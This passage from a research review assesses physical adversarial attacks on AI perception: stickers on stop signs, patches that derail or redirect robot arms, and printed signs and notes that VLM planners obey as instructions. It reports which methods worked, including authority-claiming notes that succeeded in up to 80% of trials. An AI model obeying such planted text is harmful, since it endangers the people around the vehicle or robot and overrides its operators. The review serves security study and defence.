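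The team cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, which a car would not do. When they used looser, partly random crops, the classifier still got the sign wrong 90% of the time on average, but gave the attacker's chosen answer only 70% of the time.

### The objection from distance and angle

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving camera defeats such attacks because it films the sign at many sizes and angles, and a pattern works at only a few of them. They tested mainly against YOLO, a detector rather than a classifier, meaning that it draws a box around each object in the picture and labels each box. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. With one attack method, YOLO found 45% as many altered signs as clean ones from half a metre, and 96%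 as many from a metre and a half.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. None of the attacks used a method like expectation over transformation, which optimizes a pattern to work at different distances. YOLO detected only 28% of the clean prints from the further distance, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. One pattern, computed against a classifier, worked better from further away.

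Lu, Sibai and colleagues made a much better second objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017). They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos that Eykholt and colleagues had made, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues attributed the difference from the original results to cropping. A sign cropped tightly and resized to 32 pixels across looks much the same from 5 feet as from 40, so the original test had removed most of the variation it was meant to include. A detector's own boxes are looser, and their positions vary slightly each time. The paper claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune.

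Two months later, three of the same four researchers fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) covered a stop sign with patterns computed against Faster R-CNN and drove past it. Of three patterns, only the most garish had a clear effect. The detector found that sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for a clean sign nearby. It found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames (17%) against trees and 65 of 132 (49%) against the sky. Most detections of the altered sign came at close range. Patterns that covered only a small part of the sign rarely worked.

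### Better attacks on detectors

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used a smaller pattern, printed as two rectangles and stuck on a stop sign. Their first patterns had failed as soon as the sign changed position, so they randomly moved and rotated the sign within the image while computing this one. They filmed the sign at distances of up to 30 feet. YOLO missed it in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85.0%) and 146 of 230 outdoors (63.5%).

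The team also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the pattern. Outdoors, it missed the sign in only 47 of 249 frames (18.9%). Even that figure may overstate how well the attack transfers, because detectors also miss some unaltered signs and the results include no count for one. In a rougher experiment, stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO report stop signs that weren't there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

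Later attacks covered longer distances. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested attacks from 1 to 25 metres and reported success rates of up to 92.4%. They nested one pattern inside another to make a detector detect a false sign, using the inner pattern for close range and the outer one for long range. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes altered adverts and logos that a classifier classified as traffic signs in over 95% of tests, so an attacker need not touch a real sign. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia and Lu (2022) attacked a newer version of YOLO as it processed live video.

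The first objection had therefore failed as a claim about vision models. But Lu and colleagues had also argued that a car would still make the right decision if it detected the sign in most frames, and no one tested the whole system, from camera to brakes, until much later.

### From missed frames to missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs carrying the leading attacks and filmed them from the position of a car in its lane. They divided the approach, from 45 metres to 4, into nine distance ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each. They then fed those rates into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames in one range, the simulator randomly discarded 60% of its sightings there. The simulated car otherwise used realistic software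 to track objects between frames, plan the route and work the brakes.

The simulated car never ran a stop sign. The team tried five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs of each, and the violation rate was 0% every time. Yet the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues had a model-level success rate of 71.2% against YOLO v2. The detection rates by distance largely explain this:

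| Distance to sign | Clean sign detected | Stickered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m (five ranges) | 0% | 0–0.1% |

The 71.2% is the average share of missed frames over the nine ranges. In five of the nine, YOLO v2 also failed to detect an unaltered stop sign. The same calculation for the unaltered sign gives a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the stickers added about five percentage points, nearly all of them within the last ten metres.

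A car also doesn't need to see the sign for the whole approach. It needs to see it in time to brake, and the distance it needs is:

d = v² / (2a)

Here *v* is the car's speed and *a* its deceleration. At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), hard braking at 6 metres per second squared stops the car in about 20 metres. An attack that hides the sign at 40 metres but not at 25 therefore fails, because the car can still stop in time. Zhao and colleagues' attack on YOLO v3 failed for this reason. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames.

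Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the braking distance. They computed each pattern only for the distances where detection matters, from where the detector first detects a clean sign to the last point at which the car can still stop. They also sampled each apparent sign size about as often as a moving car would record it. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed records more frames of a small sign than of a large one. The number of frames at width *s* falls as 1/*s*², whereas earlier attackers had treated all widths as equally common. With both changes, violation rates rose from zero to about 70% on average. On YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the car ran the sign in all ten runs. At 25 mph it did so in one of ten, and only after a further adjustment to the pattern.

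The 0% figure comes from attacks that were not designed for the right distances, and even for those attacks it doesn't hold for every car. When the team varied the tracking software and the brakes, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average. All of these violations happened with gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, which increases the stopping distance at 35 mph to 36 metres, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away. Patterned T-shirts that hide pedestrians did more harm. The original pattern led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs and the redesigned one in 82%, though the results include no runs with an ordinary shirt for comparison.

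The simulator may also have understated the risk to the car. It discarded sightings independently in each frame, but a real pattern that works at one moment will probably still work a tenth of a second later. Clustered misses are more likely to produce the several misses in a row that make tracking software forget an object.

### Four cars on a rooftop

Few researchers had tried these attacks on cars sold to the public. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system on the road, and Jia and Lu's attack also worked on one unnamed model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented 2023 and 2024 models from popular brands. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belonged to which car.

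All four cars recognise signs with a camera and show them to the driver. One displays stop signs, two display speed limits and one displays both, which makes five functions to attack. The team rebuilt three published sign-hiding attacks, by Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and Lu. They computed each attack on two surrogate detectors and tested it against all five functions, which made 30 combinations. They drove each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

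The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked on all three drives in the other two, which both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. That is a success rate of 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to models the attackers hadn't used.

The published rates didn't predict which attack would do best. Jia and Lu's attack had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed everywhere. One of the two successes came from Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had the lowest rate, 18.9%, measured on Faster R-CNN.

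The 6.67% figure is an average over combinations in which the attack always worked and combinations in which it never did, so it is not the chance that a given car misses a given sign. The failures on the other three cars do not make the vulnerable car any safer. An attacker who can buy or rent the same model can find out in an afternoon which kind of combination they have. Each combination was also tested on only three drives. An attack that worked half the time would fail all three drives one time in eight, though 84 failures without a single success make it unlikely that many of the 28 failed combinations were like that.

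### A car that remembers the sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars store signs by location, a design they call spatial memorisation. They parked each car, held up a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Those three cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there, and cleared it from memory only after passing its stored position. Ordinary tracking software discards an object within about three seconds after it disappears.

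Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it, because a single sighting is enough for the car to remember. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Let *h* be the chance of hiding the real sign at any one moment, *f* the chance of faking one, and *m* the number of moments in the approach. If the moments are independent:

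chance of hiding the sign = h^m

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f)^m

Suppose the camera can make out a sign from 45 metres and the car needs one second to register it. At 5 mph the approach takes 20 seconds, so *m* is 20. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second hides it for the whole approach only 12% of the time, since 0.9^20 is about 0.12. An attack with a 10% chance of faking a sign in each second succeeds at least once in 88% of approaches.

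At 30 mph the same approach lasts just over three seconds, and with *m* at 3 the chance of hiding the sign rises to 73% and the chance of faking one falls to 27%. Wang, Xie and colleagues assume two to five moments at normal driving speeds. Under their model, hiding a sign was therefore much harder in the 5 mph rooftop test than it would be on a city street, and the 6.67% may understate how well the same stickers would work in traffic.

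The moments are also correlated, because whether a pattern suits the light and the camera will tend to decide whether it works or fails throughout an approach. If every approach were all or nothing, the 90% attack would hide the sign in 90% of approaches and the 10% attack would fake a sign in 10%, at any speed. The truth probably lies between these figures and those that assume independence. The two attacks that succeeded on the rooftop look closer to all or nothing, because in three successful drives at 5 mph the car failed to register the sign for about a minute in total.

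Most of the attack patterns probably didn't transfer to the cars' private models. Memory for signs can't be the whole reason for the 28 failures, because all six attacks on the stop-sign function failed on the one car without it, and the car that two attacks fooled has it.

The same arithmetic changes which attack looks more dangerous, from hiding a stop sign to faking one. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested printed signs outdoors against ordinary detectors, then used their formulas to estimate success rates at 25 to 35 mph. They estimated that Zhao and colleagues' method would hide a stop sign in 12.4% of approaches and fake one in 64.2%, on six models that the attacker hadn't used. Wang and Xie's team also drove real cars, but tested only hiding. Nobody has yet reported a comparable test of faking across several commercial models, although the theory predicts that fake signs would succeed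 most often.

A VLA that acts only on the current picture lacks this protection. If a pattern hides the mug at the moment the gripper should close, the robot can't use the clear view it had two seconds earlier. A robot whose software keeps a list of the objects it has found would be harder to fool this way, but one false sighting could add an object that isn't there. Deployers can usefully ask integrators whether the robot remembers what it has seen, what it takes to add an object to that memory, and what removes one.

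### Driving patches in 2026

Newer work attacks more of the driving software, but its physical tests are mostly thinner than those of 2018. (Signs whose words a vehicle's language model may obey are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed one patch against two detectors at once, so that it would exploit weaknesses they share. The digital results are solid. On a third detector, the patch cut a standard accuracy score to 32.1, compared with 56.2 for a patch of random noise. For the printed patch, the paper gives only example photographs, without the number of trials, a success rate or a control patch, so we can tell that it can work but not how often.

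*Off the Rails* (2026) tests attacks on planners that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Its "physical" patches were only added to recorded driving data. On one recording, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners. But against one of them, a random texture also scored 100% without changing the collision rate, which casts doubt on the score. Over a much larger set of recordings, the patch lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%.

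*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues that the field most needs closed-loop tests on real hardware, partly because so many attacks that succeed against a model alone have failed against a complete vehicle. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers programmed a test vehicle to drive straight ahead, then showed its camera a sequence of patches meant to steer it left, straight on and right. In both environments they tried, the steering followed the patches through the whole sequence. They displayed the patches on a phone screen, which gives off its own light and can switch between patterns, so the result doesn't establish that a printed sheet would have the same effect. It does show that an attacker can control a moving machine's direction from moment to moment through its camera alone. An attacker would need the same kind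 of control to make a robot arm put a parcel in the wrong bin.

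## Evidence from robot arms

Printed patches have made real robot arms fail at simple tasks in several laboratories. In one laboratory, a patch made an arm pick up the wrong object in about half of 15 runs. It is hard to tell how much of this the computed patterns caused, because none of the four physical experiments in the table below tested a random patch for comparison. None of them measured whether the patches make an arm more likely to hurt someone.

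Researchers test mostly in simulation, usually on LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 tabletop tasks in four groups of ten. One group has longer tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. A run counts as a failure if the robot doesn't finish within a set number of steps, so an arm that hovers beside a bowl gets the same score as one that knocks it off the table.

### A hundred runs on one arm

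In simulation, Wang and colleagues' best patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 100% in all four groups. They computed one version on a model trained in the simulator and another on a model trained on recordings of real robots, and both reached 100%. Their results tables label the second version "Physical", but those runs were also simulated. Software pasted both versions into every picture at a fixed spot, square to the camera and in exactly the right colours.

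On the real UR10e arm with one fixed webcam, a printed patch caused just over 43% of 100 runs to fail. The attack was presumably white-box, since the team computed its patches on OpenVLA models, but the paper doesn't name the model that controlled the arm.

Wang and colleagues write in the paper's supplement that they added the patch only in cases where the model had already succeeded, which partly settles whether the 43% includes ordinary failures. They don't report how often the arm failed without the patch.

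The baseline failure rate remains above zero even after researchers exclude the failed attempts. Suppose an arm succeeds in 80% of its attempts at a task, and the failures occur at random. If the researchers repeat, again without a patch, only the attempts that succeeded, about 20% of them will fail. If 43% then fail with a patch, the patch has added only 23 percentage points to the failure rate.

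How much this matters depends on how reliably the UR10e repeated its successes. On another laboratory's arm, with no patch in view, OpenVLA failed 28% of the time at one task and 42% at another. Ordinary failure could explain much of the 43% if the UR10e was that unreliable, but if it nearly always repeated its successes, the patch explains almost all of it.

### Fifty runs per condition

The 28% and 42% figures come from the partial-observation attack by a different team, also cited as Wang and colleagues (2026). Their physical result is much better supported because they measured the arm's performance with and without the patch.

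They ran OpenVLA on a ROKAE industrial arm with one overhead camera. The patch was an 18-centimetre square on a rigid stand, roughly facing the camera. For each of two tasks, they did 50 runs without the patch and 50 with it. With the patch, success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58% to 8%.

The attacker in this study sees only the start of a run, but in practice needs something close to a copy of the model. The method uses the model's attention maps, which indicate how strongly each word of the instruction draws on each part of the picture, to decide where to put the patch, then uses the model's internals to compute the pattern. The team calls this grey-box access.

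With that copy, computing a patch took about 50 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 6 to 13 minutes for a method that uses the whole run. In simulation, patches computed from the first 30 steps produced an average failure rate of 81%, and those from the first 10 steps produced 59%.

The simulated failure rates are hard to interpret. On the longer tasks, the paper gives a failure rate of only 12% for one of the older attacks, but the first team found that OpenVLA failed 46.3% of the time on those tasks without any attack, and an attack shouldn't make a robot more reliable. The paper may have left out runs that fail without a patch, although its definition of the rate doesn't say so. The physical results don't have this problem because the paper also reports the success rates without a patch.

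### Nine failures out of nine

*When Robots Obey the Patch* has the most dramatic physical result and the least detail. The supplement describes three kinds of task, each apparently run three times with the patch in different positions, and the robot failed every time. The researchers call this a black-box attack, but they don't name the robot or the model controlling it, say how many cameras it had, or report how often it failed without the patch.

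Nine failures in a row would be very unlikely for a robot that normally succeeds, so the patched scene probably had a strong effect. But the result fits poorly with simulations in the same paper, *When Robots Obey the Patch*, where two variants of OpenVLA still succeeded in 40.25% and 61.5% of runs against patches computed from real-robot recordings. According to the supplement, real robots should be harder to disrupt than simulated ones, because smoothing of the arm's path and mechanical slack absorb some bad actions.

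Patch size is one possible explanation. On one variant, the robot succeeded in 79.75% of runs when the simulated patch covered 3% of the picture, 61.5% when it covered 5%, and 20.75% when it covered 10%. A sheet of paper near a real camera can easily fill more than 5% of its view.

### Attacks on less closely related models

The patches were also tested in simulation on π0, which differs from OpenVLA in its architecture, its training data and the way it produces actions. Patches computed on OpenVLA in the simulator cut π0's success rate from 92% to 86%, and patches computed from real-robot recordings cut it to 83.5%. Each figure covers 400 runs. Two of the older patches left π0 at 92% or above, so a change of a point or two means little. The falls of 6 and 8.5 points are probably real but small, and without a random-patch control, they could be due to the visual clutter that any patch adds.

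Wang and colleagues got a similar result with LLaRA. They tested it at four levels of difficulty with patches made using OpenVLA. The maximum rise in LLaRA's failure rate ranged from 6 to 15 percentage points across the levels, and the largest was from 11.9% to 27.2%.

The newer *VLA-Hijack* attack makes the model mistake the patch for its own arm. The paper reports an average failure rate of 63.68% across 12 simulated models that the attacker hadn't used, at least 42 percentage points higher than the older attacks in its comparison. Results varied widely, and one group of tasks on CronusVLA was barely affected.

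The patch that Liu and colleagues computed on FastWAM in November 2026 cut π0's success much further, to about 25%. Their results with random patches suggest that much of the additional drop came from where they put the patch rather than from a better pattern.

### What a meaningless pattern does

Liu and colleagues tested five policies in simulation, each with an external camera and a wrist camera. They laid a flat sheet under the first object the robot had to move. The sheets had either a computed pattern or random colours. Each success rate in the table comes from 400 runs.

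| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% |

For FastWAM, the random sheet accounts for 33 points of the 60-percentage-point drop caused by the computed patch. For LaWAM, it accounts for about 7 of 57. Without a random-patch control, researchers could therefore attribute to the attacker's design about twice the effect it had on FastWAM, while being nearly right about LaWAM.

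The effect also depends on the task. FastWAM's success rate beside the random sheet fell from 93% to 42% on the longer tasks, but only from 95% to 83% on another group.

A patch's position can matter more than its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the computed patch to three fixed places on the table, FastWAM succeeded in 76% to 85% of runs. The patch did less damage there than the random sheet did under the object. Similarly, the random sheet lowered π0's success rate by 17 percentage points. *When Robots Obey the Patch* kept its computed patches clear of the objects, and they lowered π0's success rate by 6 to 8 points.

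In other studies, the harm from random patterns varies widely. Wang and colleagues' noise patch raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by about five percentage points. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, found a far larger effect on the longer tasks, where a patch of random colours cut the original OpenVLA's success rate from 54.2% to 24.2%. The newer OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 91% to 80% on the same tasks, and on another group of tasks the patch did not lower it.

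An ordinary-looking picture can do similar harm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* disguises its attack as a natural image, so the researchers also tested the unaltered image, which raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. An older attack adapted to black-box access reached 42.3%, so nearly all of its apparent success could have come from the picture's presence. The paper's new black-box attack reached 86%, which is too high for the picture's presence alone to explain.

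The results vary too much to subtract the random-patch figure in one study from the result of another. But that figure can provide a rough check on the physical trials with 50 runs per condition. If the board on its stand, whatever its pattern, did as much harm as random colours did to OpenVLA in the worst of these results, it would remove about 55% of the arm's successes. Success with the bottle and pot would then have fallen from 72% to about 32%, but it fell to 12%. The computed pattern therefore probably contributed to the drop, though it may have caused much less than the full 60 percentage points.

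The random-patch results should concern deployers even if nobody attacks their robots, because a new poster or a patterned tablecloth could reduce some robots' successes by a third.

### Making the arm do something else

Wang et al. and *Hidden in Plain Sight* both describe targeted attacks, which push the policy towards an action the attacker has chosen, but their main simulation tables count failed tasks and so are evidence only of disruption. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also reports that printed patches repeatedly produced chosen behaviours on a real Franka arm with one fixed camera.

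*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* sets a stricter test, in which the robot must finish the attacker's task while still receiving the user's instruction. The physical experiment used a small SO-101 arm running a VLA of the GR00T design. Without a patch, the arm picked up a toy bee in all 15 runs when asked for it, and a watch in 14 of 15. The researchers then stuck a patch on the wall and asked for the bee. The arm picked up the watch in 8 of 15 runs with their new patch, and in 4 of 15 with a patch made by an older method that uses fixed recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task.

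The experiment shows that a printed patch can redirect a real arm. It is much weaker evidence that the new method is better, since luck could easily produce a gap of 8 to 4 with 15 runs each. The researchers don't say how many of the new patch's other seven runs ended with the arm picking up the bee and how many ended with it picking up nothing.

The lack of a random-patch control matters less here than in the disruption experiments, because clutter often makes a robot fail but rarely makes it complete one particular other task. In the paper's simulations, random patterns led the robot to complete the other task at most 1.6% of the time. On a real table with only a few objects, a disrupted arm would be somewhat more likely to grab the watch by accident.

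The method requires white-box access and repeated runs of the robot, about 50 for each pair of tasks in simulation. Each patch works for only one intended task and one substitute. At the depot, an attacker would need one patch to send parcels meant for bin 7 to bin 3, and another to divert parcels meant for bin 9.

Redirection can also fail when the instruction or the model changes slightly. In one simulated environment, the strongest patch redirected the robot in 72.8% of runs with the original instruction. The rate fell to 19.6% when the researchers reworded the instruction without changing its meaning, and to 16.4% when they added a harmless sentence about the scene. On a variant of the same model, the patches worked in at most 12% of runs. But in another environment, digital noise spread over the whole picture worked almost as well after rewording. The patch and noise tests used different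 models as well as different kinds of attack, so it isn't clear whether the model or the kind of attack made the patch so fragile.

Liu and colleagues' patch falls between disruption and redirection, because the attacker chooses which object the robot mishandles but not what the robot does instead. That could be enough for an attacker who wants to spoil one item in an order, but not for one who wants to steal it.

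### After the patch has gone

All of these experiments kept the patch in view while the robot worked. Wu and colleagues tested what happens if the patch disappears partway through. They used Xu and colleagues' encoder-based attack against OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, digitally pasting the patch into the images from both cameras.

They began counting when the patch first changed the robot's actions clearly more than a random patch would. After a further zero, one, two or five sequences of actions, they saved the exact state of the simulation, removed the patch, and let the robot continue with clean pictures. Each sequence lasts 0.4 seconds, so five take two seconds. On the longer tasks, the robot went on to finish in this share of runs:

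| Time after the patch took effect | Computed patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 94.6% |
| 2 s | 36.2% | 95.7% |

All runs without a patch finished, because the comparison left out those that would have failed anyway. In a second group of tasks, 39.3% of runs recovered after two seconds of exposure to the computed patch, compared with 93.3% for the random patch.

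The computed patch's errors do more harm than their size or any constant direction can explain. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors of the same size, first in random directions and then in one constant direction. After two seconds, 89.9% of the runs with random errors and 87% of those with errors in one direction still recovered. The experiment doesn't identify why the patch does more harm, but its errors may take the arm to places where the policy is especially poor at correcting itself.

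In the remaining runs, no object left the workspace, and every failure came from running out of steps. Some of those robots might have finished with a longer time limit, so "unrecoverable" would be too strong a word for these runs.

The original OpenVLA did worse. After the equivalent of two seconds, 3% of runs recovered from the computed patch and 42.4% from the random one, though this comparison had only 33 matched runs. The two models are closely related, and no one has yet reported a similar test on a real arm.

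If the result holds on real arms, a patterned shirt that crosses the camera's view for a few seconds could cause a pick to fail even if the wearer leaves before it finishes. At the depot, the damage should usually be limited to that parcel, provided the arm returns to a familiar starting position before the next one. In a long task with no such reset, more of the work is at risk.

### Patterns on the object itself

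Tex3D and a second attack from 2026, UniTexture, compute 3D textures, which are patterns for the surface of the object the robot handles. The software models the object's shape, so the pattern looks right from every camera and turns with the object. Liu and colleagues point out a drawback: the texture depends on the shape it was made for. Their own attack uses a flat sheet, which can be placed under any object.

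Textures deserve attention mainly because the pattern is on the object itself. Liu and colleagues' patch did the most harm when it was right beside the object, and a texture is always that close. It also fills more of the wrist camera's picture as the gripper approaches. A cardboard box is about the easiest shape for a parcel sender to cover with one.

This argument still relies on related experiments. Athalye and colleagues' 3D-printed turtle showed that an adversarial texture can still work after printing and from different viewpoints, but it only had to fool a classifier, not mislead an arm through a whole grasp, during which the gripper covers part of the pattern. The redirection study groups Tex3D with attacks that impose particular actions or paths, and notes that these don't specify what task the robot should complete instead. A texture that makes the arm drop a parcel is therefore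 a more realistic threat than one that makes the arm put it in a chosen bin.

### Danger to people

Wang and colleagues write that the erratic movements of their patched arm pose "significant risks to human safety". This is a reasonable worry about a powerful industrial arm, but they didn't measure the arm's speed, its force or its distance from anyone. Their 43% is a rate of failed tasks, not dangerous movements.

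In the partial-observation study's simulations, the patch usually turned the arm's direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees at the first step after it appeared. Wang and colleagues sometimes saw the simulated gripper leave the camera's view. In Wu and colleagues' longer simulated tasks, the arm touched the scene for an average of 8.9 steps with the computed patch, 3.9 with the random patch and 0.5 with no patch. More contact is a bad sign, but simulated contact with a cabinet is weak evidence of what a real gripper would do to a person's hand.

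To estimate the danger, researchers would have to measure how fast the patched arm moves, how far it strays from its normal path and how hard it hits a dummy, with the robot's safety functions switched on. The table therefore lists danger separately from disruption and redirection.

| Study | Model and attacker's access | Cameras | Runs and control | Disruption | Redirection | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
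| Wang and colleagues (2024), real arm | Model not named; presumably white-box | One, fixed | 100 with patch; no random patch; unpatched failures left out | Just over 43% failed | Not tested on the arm | Asserted, not measured |
| Wang and colleagues (2026), real arm | OpenVLA; grey-box | One, overhead | 100 with patch, 100 without; no random patch | Success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% | Not tested | Not measured |
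| *When Robots Obey the Patch*, real robot | Model not named; black-box | Not stated | Apparently 9 with patch; no count without; no random patch | All failed | Not tested | Not measured |
| *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, real arm | GR00T design; white-box | Not stated | 15 per patch; 15 per task without; no random patch | Not reported separately | 8 of 15; older method 4 of 15 | Not measured |
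| Liu and colleagues, simulation | π0; black-box, patch computed on FastWAM | External and wrist | 400 per condition; random patch | Success fell from 93% to 24.25%; random patch 76.25% | Attacker chooses the object, not the outcome | Not measured |
| Wu and colleagues, simulation | OpenVLA-OFT; access to its encoders | External and wrist | 69 matched runs at two seconds, longer tasks; random patch | 36.2% recovered after removal; random patch 95.7% | Not tested | Contact with the scene only |

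## Signs and speech that a robot takes as instructions

An attacker needs the robot's model, or one that behaves like it, to compute a patch, but may need only words if the robot's model can read text. Researchers use the term "physical prompt injection" for words in a robot's surroundings that its model treats as instructions.

Older vision systems lacked this weakness because they could only choose from a fixed set of answers. The classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked sorted 17 kinds of road sign, so no sentence on a poster could have made it plan a left turn. A vision-language model is trained on huge numbers of pictures that contain writing, so it can read an unfamiliar sign and interpret its instructions. The same language backbone processes both the writing in the picture and the operator's instruction, and only the model's training determines which it follows.

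### Signs aimed at drones and cars

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs on three vision-language planners. One chooses a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, one chooses a car's next action, and one helps a drone find a particular police car. They tested each planner with both OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o and the small open-weight model InternVL2.5 8B.

The team used a second language model to propose short phrases, tried them on the planner, and fed the results back to get better phrases. Software then searched for the combination of phrase and colours that worked on the most pictures. The method requires repeated queries to the model and knowledge of the developer's standing instructions to the planner, but it doesn't require a gradient, which is a calculation of how each change to the picture would alter the output.

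The table shows the share of pictures for which the planner gave the attacker's chosen answer. Software inserted the signs into simulated scenes or, for driving, real street photographs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Driving | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |

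The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for tracking, "up to 95.5%", but its results don't contain that number and its conclusion gives a maximum of 93%. The results without a sign matter more than this discrepancy. InternVL gave the attacker's answer in 29.4% of driving pictures that had no sign, so the sign added only about 25 percentage points.

On pictures the search had not used, the signs worked about as well against GPT-4o (71% to 91%), but against InternVL the tracking figure fell from 92.5% to 66.5%. A sign tuned to a single landing picture did better on that picture but much worse on new ones (48.4%), a trade-off that patch designers also face.

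How much the colours matter depends on the task. In tracking, the team's phrases fooled GPT-4o in 86.5% of pictures even in plain colours, so a sign written in marker pen would work nearly as well as one made with the full method. For landing, plain colours cut the attack's success rate from 72.8% to 25.5%. With optimised colours but poorly chosen words, success against GPT-4o was 6.3% for landing and zero for tracking, so the mere presence of a sign can't explain the higher rates.

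Some of the signs carried false information rather than instructions. In the tracking task, the attacker put false markings on an ordinary car, and in the landing task, a sign labeled the dangerous roof as safe. A planner that ignores every instruction in the scene could still accept a false label as fact, and deployers often buy a planner because it can read facts from labels.

Only the landing task had a test in which the planner's answers controlled the machine's movements. In that test, run in a flight simulator, the drone always chose the safe roof when the sign was absent but flew to the unsafe one in 92% of runs when it was present.

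The team also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle blocked the way, so the right answer was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed for 87.8% of the photographs with the sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with the sign to one side, compared with 4.3% with no sign. InternVL did so for 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively, compared with 17.4% with no sign. These figures are for commands issued in response to photographs, not collisions. The team removed the objects that held the signs for the comparison photographs, so there was no test with a harmless sign.

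In one published example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to think the move was safe. The model already had the information it needed to stop, so more accurate vision would not have helped.

### Notes on a sorting table

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the depot's, putting plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. An overhead camera photographed a real table beside a robot arm, with a printed note below the baskets. The model received the photograph and a command, and returned the item to pick, the basket to use and a list of steps. The arm never moved, so the experiment measured only errors in the plans.

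Across 5,670 trials, the notes produced the attacker's intended result 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly greeting on the same piece of paper never did, so the wording of the notes was responsible. This is less evidence than 5,670 different tests would provide, because the team ran each of 567 combinations of 63 photographs, three commands and three models ten times, with the models' randomness set to the minimum.

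The averages combine notes that never worked with notes that nearly always did. The team wrote 20 notes in four categories:

| Category of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poses as an ordinary workplace label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewrites the sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Contradicts the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| Claims authority, such as an operator's | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |

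Each range covers the three phrasings of the operator's command. An attacker who can try a few notes will keep the best one, so the averages understate the threat. One note that claimed authority succeeded in 80% of trials across the three models. It must have worked at least 40% of the time on Qwen, whose average was 5.0%, even if it worked every time on GPT-4o and Gemini.

Spelling out the whole sorting rule in the operator's command didn't protect the robot. Gemini's overall rate was 41.2% with that command, up from 21.3% with the simplest one. Notes that rewrote the rule worked only with the detailed command, presumably because the others gave no rule to rewrite.

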